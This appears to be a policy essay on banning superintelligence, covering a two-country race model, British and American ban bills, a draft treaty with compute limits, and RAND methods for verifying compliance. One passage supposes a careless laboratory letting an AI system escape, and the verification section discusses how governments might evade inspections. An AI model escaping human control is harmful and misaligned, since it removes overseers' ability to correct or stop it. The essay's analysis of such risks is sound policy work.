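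There is only partial moral agreement on banning superintelligence. Most American voters in one poll backed a ban, but neither the American nor the British government wants one. Supporters can take some comfort from 1995, when the United States went from sole opponent to supporter of an earlier ban in eight months. But governments agreed that nobody should clone a baby even though they disagreed about almost everything else concerning embryos. There is no comparable agreement about superintelligence, which many people hope will cure diseases.

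Detection is the condition that superintelligence meets least well. Doctors can examine a blinded soldier, and a DNA test could expose a cloned child. Catching people after they break those rules is enough, because one violation would not end the world. Enforcers of a superintelligence ban must detect the work before anyone finishes it, so the ban must cover production, which the laser negotiators left out. Large training runs need buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide, but only people who test a model can see the abilities that make it dangerous.

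States have closed this gap for chemical weapons. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the 1993 convention added bans on production and possession, with an international body to carry out inspections. This came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol, and after many deaths from gas.

### What a quiet record can prove

These five laws are a small, non-random sample. People remember the cloning and laser bans because they seem to have worked, and adding the 1899 declarations on gas and balloons would make the record look much worse. A fair test would cover every law passed in advance, including those later repealed or forgotten.

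Even without bans, the harm from human cloning might never have happened. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with women would have caused many miscarriages. The United States has never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, and no cloned child has been confirmed there.

The absence of a harm is strong evidence that a law worked only when people have good independent reasons to think the harm was coming. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the laser protocol prevented all use of the weapons and that it had no effect. If there was an 80% chance that armies would not have used the weapons even without the protocol, thirty years without an attack should raise her confidence in it from 50% to only about 56%. If that chance was 20%, her confidence should rise to about 83%.

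A superintelligence ban would face the same problem whenever legislators had to decide whether to renew it. After ten years without a catastrophe, supporters would credit the law and opponents would say the danger had been imaginary.

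## Whether one country's law can protect humanity

Europe's ban on human cloning has held although the United States has no federal ban, partly because no country stands to gain much by cloning people. But governments expect to gain a great deal from advanced AI. The race objection to a national ban is that if one country stops its developers, others will build the same system, so the law costs a lot and protects nobody. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, said the Sanders-Casar bill would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Roll Call quoted President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The objection is therefore that *r* in the break-even condition, the share of the risk that the law removes, is close to zero.

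### The race as a game

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. As before, one unit is 1% of a year's national income. A country that builds gains 20 from the technology. If it builds alone, it gains another 30 in trade and military power, and its rival loses 30. Superintelligence also brings a chance of a catastrophe that would cost each country 1,000. To make the race objection as strong as possible, assume this chance is the same whether one country builds or both do, so a country cannot reduce the danger by holding back while its rival builds.

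The table shows the average result for one of the countries. The game is symmetrical, so the rival faces the same choices.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only this country builds | Only its rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 40 | −40 | 10 |
| 3% | 0 | 20 | −60 | −10 |
| 6% | 0 | −10 | −90 | −40 |

If the chance is 1%, both countries are better off building, and a treaty would only hurt them. If it is 3%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI, so both build and each ends up with −10 instead of 0. The race objection applies here, because a country that banned building on its own would go from −10 to −60.

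If the chance is 6%, the risk of building alone outweighs the prize, so a country does better to hold back, but only if its rival does too. On these figures, it should hold back only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival won't build. It doesn't matter why the rival doesn't build, so a chip embargo that stopped it would work as well as a promise it kept.

The race objection also assumes that the winner controls what it has built, and Trump's remark makes sense only if that is true. If nobody can control superintelligence, the extra 30 disappears, and building alone is unattractive if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%.

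### When one country should stop alone

The result changes if each project adds its own danger. Suppose each adds six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so two projects add 12. A country that builds alongside its rival then gets 20 − 120 = −100, while a country that holds back gets −30 − 60 = −90. Stopping alone is now the better choice, because the law removes half the risk. On these figures, a country should stop alone whenever its own project adds more than five percentage points to the risk.

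Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how a catastrophe would happen. A flaw common to every system would probably appear no matter who built the first one. If the danger is that one careless laboratory lets a system escape, each additional laboratory adds to the risk. The break-ins of 2026 involved several companies, which is some evidence for the second view. But a ban in a careful country could increase the danger if reckless developers built the systems instead.

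Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, largely accept the race objection to a ban by one country. They estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China made an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Six months could still be valuable if researchers were close to solving a safety problem, or if the two governments used the time to negotiate.

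A country that stops first may also persuade its rival to follow. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. This helped to produce a treaty banning them, which both countries signed in 1972. However, the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

Some countries have more influence than others because so few companies make chips, and a country that can cut off supplies may slow its rivals while it holds back itself. An embargo also gives those rivals a reason to build their own chip factories, so its effect may fade. In a House of Lords debate in January, the Conservative peer Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, and said he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might get there first (Hansard, 2026).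 A terrorist group is unlikely to do so with current methods, since leading models take thousands of expensive chips, but it would become more plausible if better algorithms greatly reduced that number.

The race objection is stronger still for Britain, because most leading developers are elsewhere. In the earlier example, a law that removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%. A British ban therefore has to be justified mainly by its influence abroad. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who opened the debate, gave a precedent for such influence. A British committee under Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, and the limit helped to set a global standard. But governments had no military reason to exceed that limit, as they may have with AI.

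### What the ban bills would do abroad

Both bills try to answer the race objection by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to try to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new AI department would have to work on this with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

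The British draft is more specific. Under clause 32 of ControlAI's text, the Home Secretary must seek an international agreement that should:

- prohibit every party from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence
- monitor and restrict the precursors
- include enough verification, inspection and enforcement to give reasonable assurance that parties comply
- let other countries join later
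- allow parties to adopt measures that induce outsiders to join.

Clause 33 would require the Home Secretary to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries every six months. Clause 35 would require an annual report to Parliament, and the first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives. Clause 34 would require the Home Secretary to prepare contingency plans in case someone was building or had built a superintelligence, in Britain or abroad. The plans would have to include how to keep the government and essential services running, and the Home Secretary would have to test them at least every six months.

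The duty is only to seek an agreement, so a minister who held the meetings without much enthusiasm would probably comply. The draft names Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as governments to consult, but lets the minister decide whether to include China. Without China, an agreement would do little to answer the race objection.

A developer could avoid the British ban by moving abroad, but under clause 38 it would have to move almost all its work. If a company trained its model in Ireland but engineers in London did a substantial part of the technical work, they could still be committing an offence.

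Both bans would take effect whether or not other countries acted. A legislature could instead pass a ban that took effect only when named rivals had adopted an equivalent one. Hansard records that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, and a conditional ban would put that condition into law. In the 6% row of the table, a country with a conditional ban would lose nothing if its rival refused to adopt one. But if each country waited for the other to move first, neither country's ban would take effect.

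The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a similar condition. It could come into force only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the advantage of refusing. About two dozen governments signed at first, and universal ratification came only in 2009, although Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that every country signed within two years.

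### Whether states already have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They say precaution is a general principle of international law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty, and that it now covers any existential risk to humanity. They then argue that the right to life in human rights law obliges each state to act on that principle.

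Whether precaution binds states in this way is disputed. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization declined to decide the question in a case about Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that it already was. Both cases concerned health or the environment. Extending the principle to AI is a reasonable analogy, since human extinction is at least as irreversible as pollution, but states have not clearly accepted that extension.

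The argument from the right to life is stronger. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that the duty to protect life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, although it relied on the right to private and family life and did not rule on the right to life. Courts can therefore require a government to pass laws against a diffuse, worldwide danger. But the Swiss case rested on decades of climate measurements, and a court might not find that extinction from AI is "reasonably foreseeable" when expert estimates of the risk differ so much.

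Even if both steps succeed, the duty may not require much. A government only has to make a serious effort, and Britain could point to its AI Security Institute as evidence of one. Enforcement is also weak against the countries that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on the right to life, and neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly could still ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and no country could veto the request. An opinion that states must regulate AI would not be binding, but it would help campaigners in national courts and parliaments.

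### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed one of the most detailed draft treaties. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades. Companies and the public could keep using today's AI.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar pause. It would already prohibit retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and better algorithms will make models trained at the threshold more capable each year.

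Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore train a small model without approval, but would reach the prohibited range very slowly. Someone who could make a hundred such clusters work together could go much faster.

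Governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factories. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to check whether the monitored chips were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant features inside the chips might later do some of this checking.

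Better algorithms could make a limit on chips ineffective, so the draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Countries that stayed out could face chip embargoes, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and costing industry and investors money. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

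### What inspectors could check

Holding back is sensible in the 6% case only for a country that is fairly sure of its rival, so the treaty depends on inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the projects a country declares follow the rules, and also that it has no undeclared ones. The paper describes six ways to do this:

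| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log what they do for confidential analysis | Needs research; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
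| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal hidden sites | In use for other weapons |

Most of the methods that need no new technology depend on people. A whistleblower programme fails if everyone involved is loyal, and interviews fail if the people questioned lie well. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

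Some simpler measures are nearly ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible within two years, since it could use the kind of fences and cameras many sites already have. The aim would be to stop anyone from removing chips unnoticed. Russia and the United States monitored each other's missile factories in a similar way under an arms control treaty.

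Several imperfect methods can be much more effective together. If three methods each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would expose it 87.5% of the time. That is just above the 83% in the example, provided that exposure stops the project. But whistleblowing and interviews aren't fully independent, because both fail if a government can frighten its engineers into silence.

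Inspection would help even if it only gave early warning. Suppose a country that discovers cheating can restart quickly, so that the cheat's advantage falls from 30 to 10. Holding back then becomes the better choice once a country is 50% sure that its rival will do the same, down from 83%.

Inspectors can't check everything in this way. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's ban on research would be much harder to verify, because two mathematicians could devise a new training method without a data centre, and interviews might be the only way to find out what they had discovered.

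### Who would control the enforcers

A worldwide system for monitoring data centres and researchers would need broad powers, which governments could abuse. Scher and colleagues would give control at first to an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could add other members. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly as technology develops. But Britain, India and Brazil would have to obey rules written by the United States and China, and their scientists might need permission to publish. Inspectors with access to every large data centre might also steal models or trade secrets.

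Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to large-scale computing, analyse data with techniques that keep it confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards work fairly well for chips but do much less to protect researchers, who would face interviews and bans on certain ideas. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie detection would be open to abuse.

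Supporters of a treaty reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger warned that a small group controlling it could make most people politically powerless, or that a state could use it to impose permanent surveillance. Scher and colleagues think their treaty carries less risk of authoritarian rule than the present race. Their draft has one advantage over the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons but forbade them to others. Its ban on training would also apply to the United States and China, so neither could use the treaty to monopolise more advanced AI.

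This reply is convincing only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the world would put up with intrusive enforcement for a long time to avoid a distant danger. Requiring member states to renew the treaty every few years would limit the damage, but it would also give a country that wanted to resume the race regular chances to leave. Letting other governments vote on the research bans and independent judges hear complaints would slow the council down but make abuse harder.

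### Diplomacy in 2026

The Lords debate on 29 January showed how far Britain is from proposing such a treaty. Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on making safety tests compulsory. Others, including the Bishop of Hereford, supported a moratorium.

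Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not propose or endorse one. She called international collaboration "essential" and pointed to a ten-member network, coordinated by Britain's AI Security Institute, that shares methods for testing AI. She also cited the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI, though Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not address the risk of extinction. She said Britain's security depended partly on being competitive in AI.

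In early September all the members of the G20, which include Britain, China and the United States, endorsed the Carolina Principles. According to Forkast, these advise applying existing rules in each sector rather than creating new regulators specifically for AI. They concern regulation within countries, so they don't rule out a treaty, but a body to monitor the world's chips would fit poorly with them.

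Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

After the visit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. A dialogue does not commit either country to stop building anything or to admit inspectors.

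Incident reports could still affect whether countries race or hold back, because each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If Washington thought the chance of catastrophe was 6% and Beijing thought it was 3%, China would build regardless of what the Americans did, and the Americans, knowing this, would build too. Reports of incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face would give both governments some of the same evidence. That might bring their estimates closer together, but both could equally conclude that the danger was small enough to keep racing.
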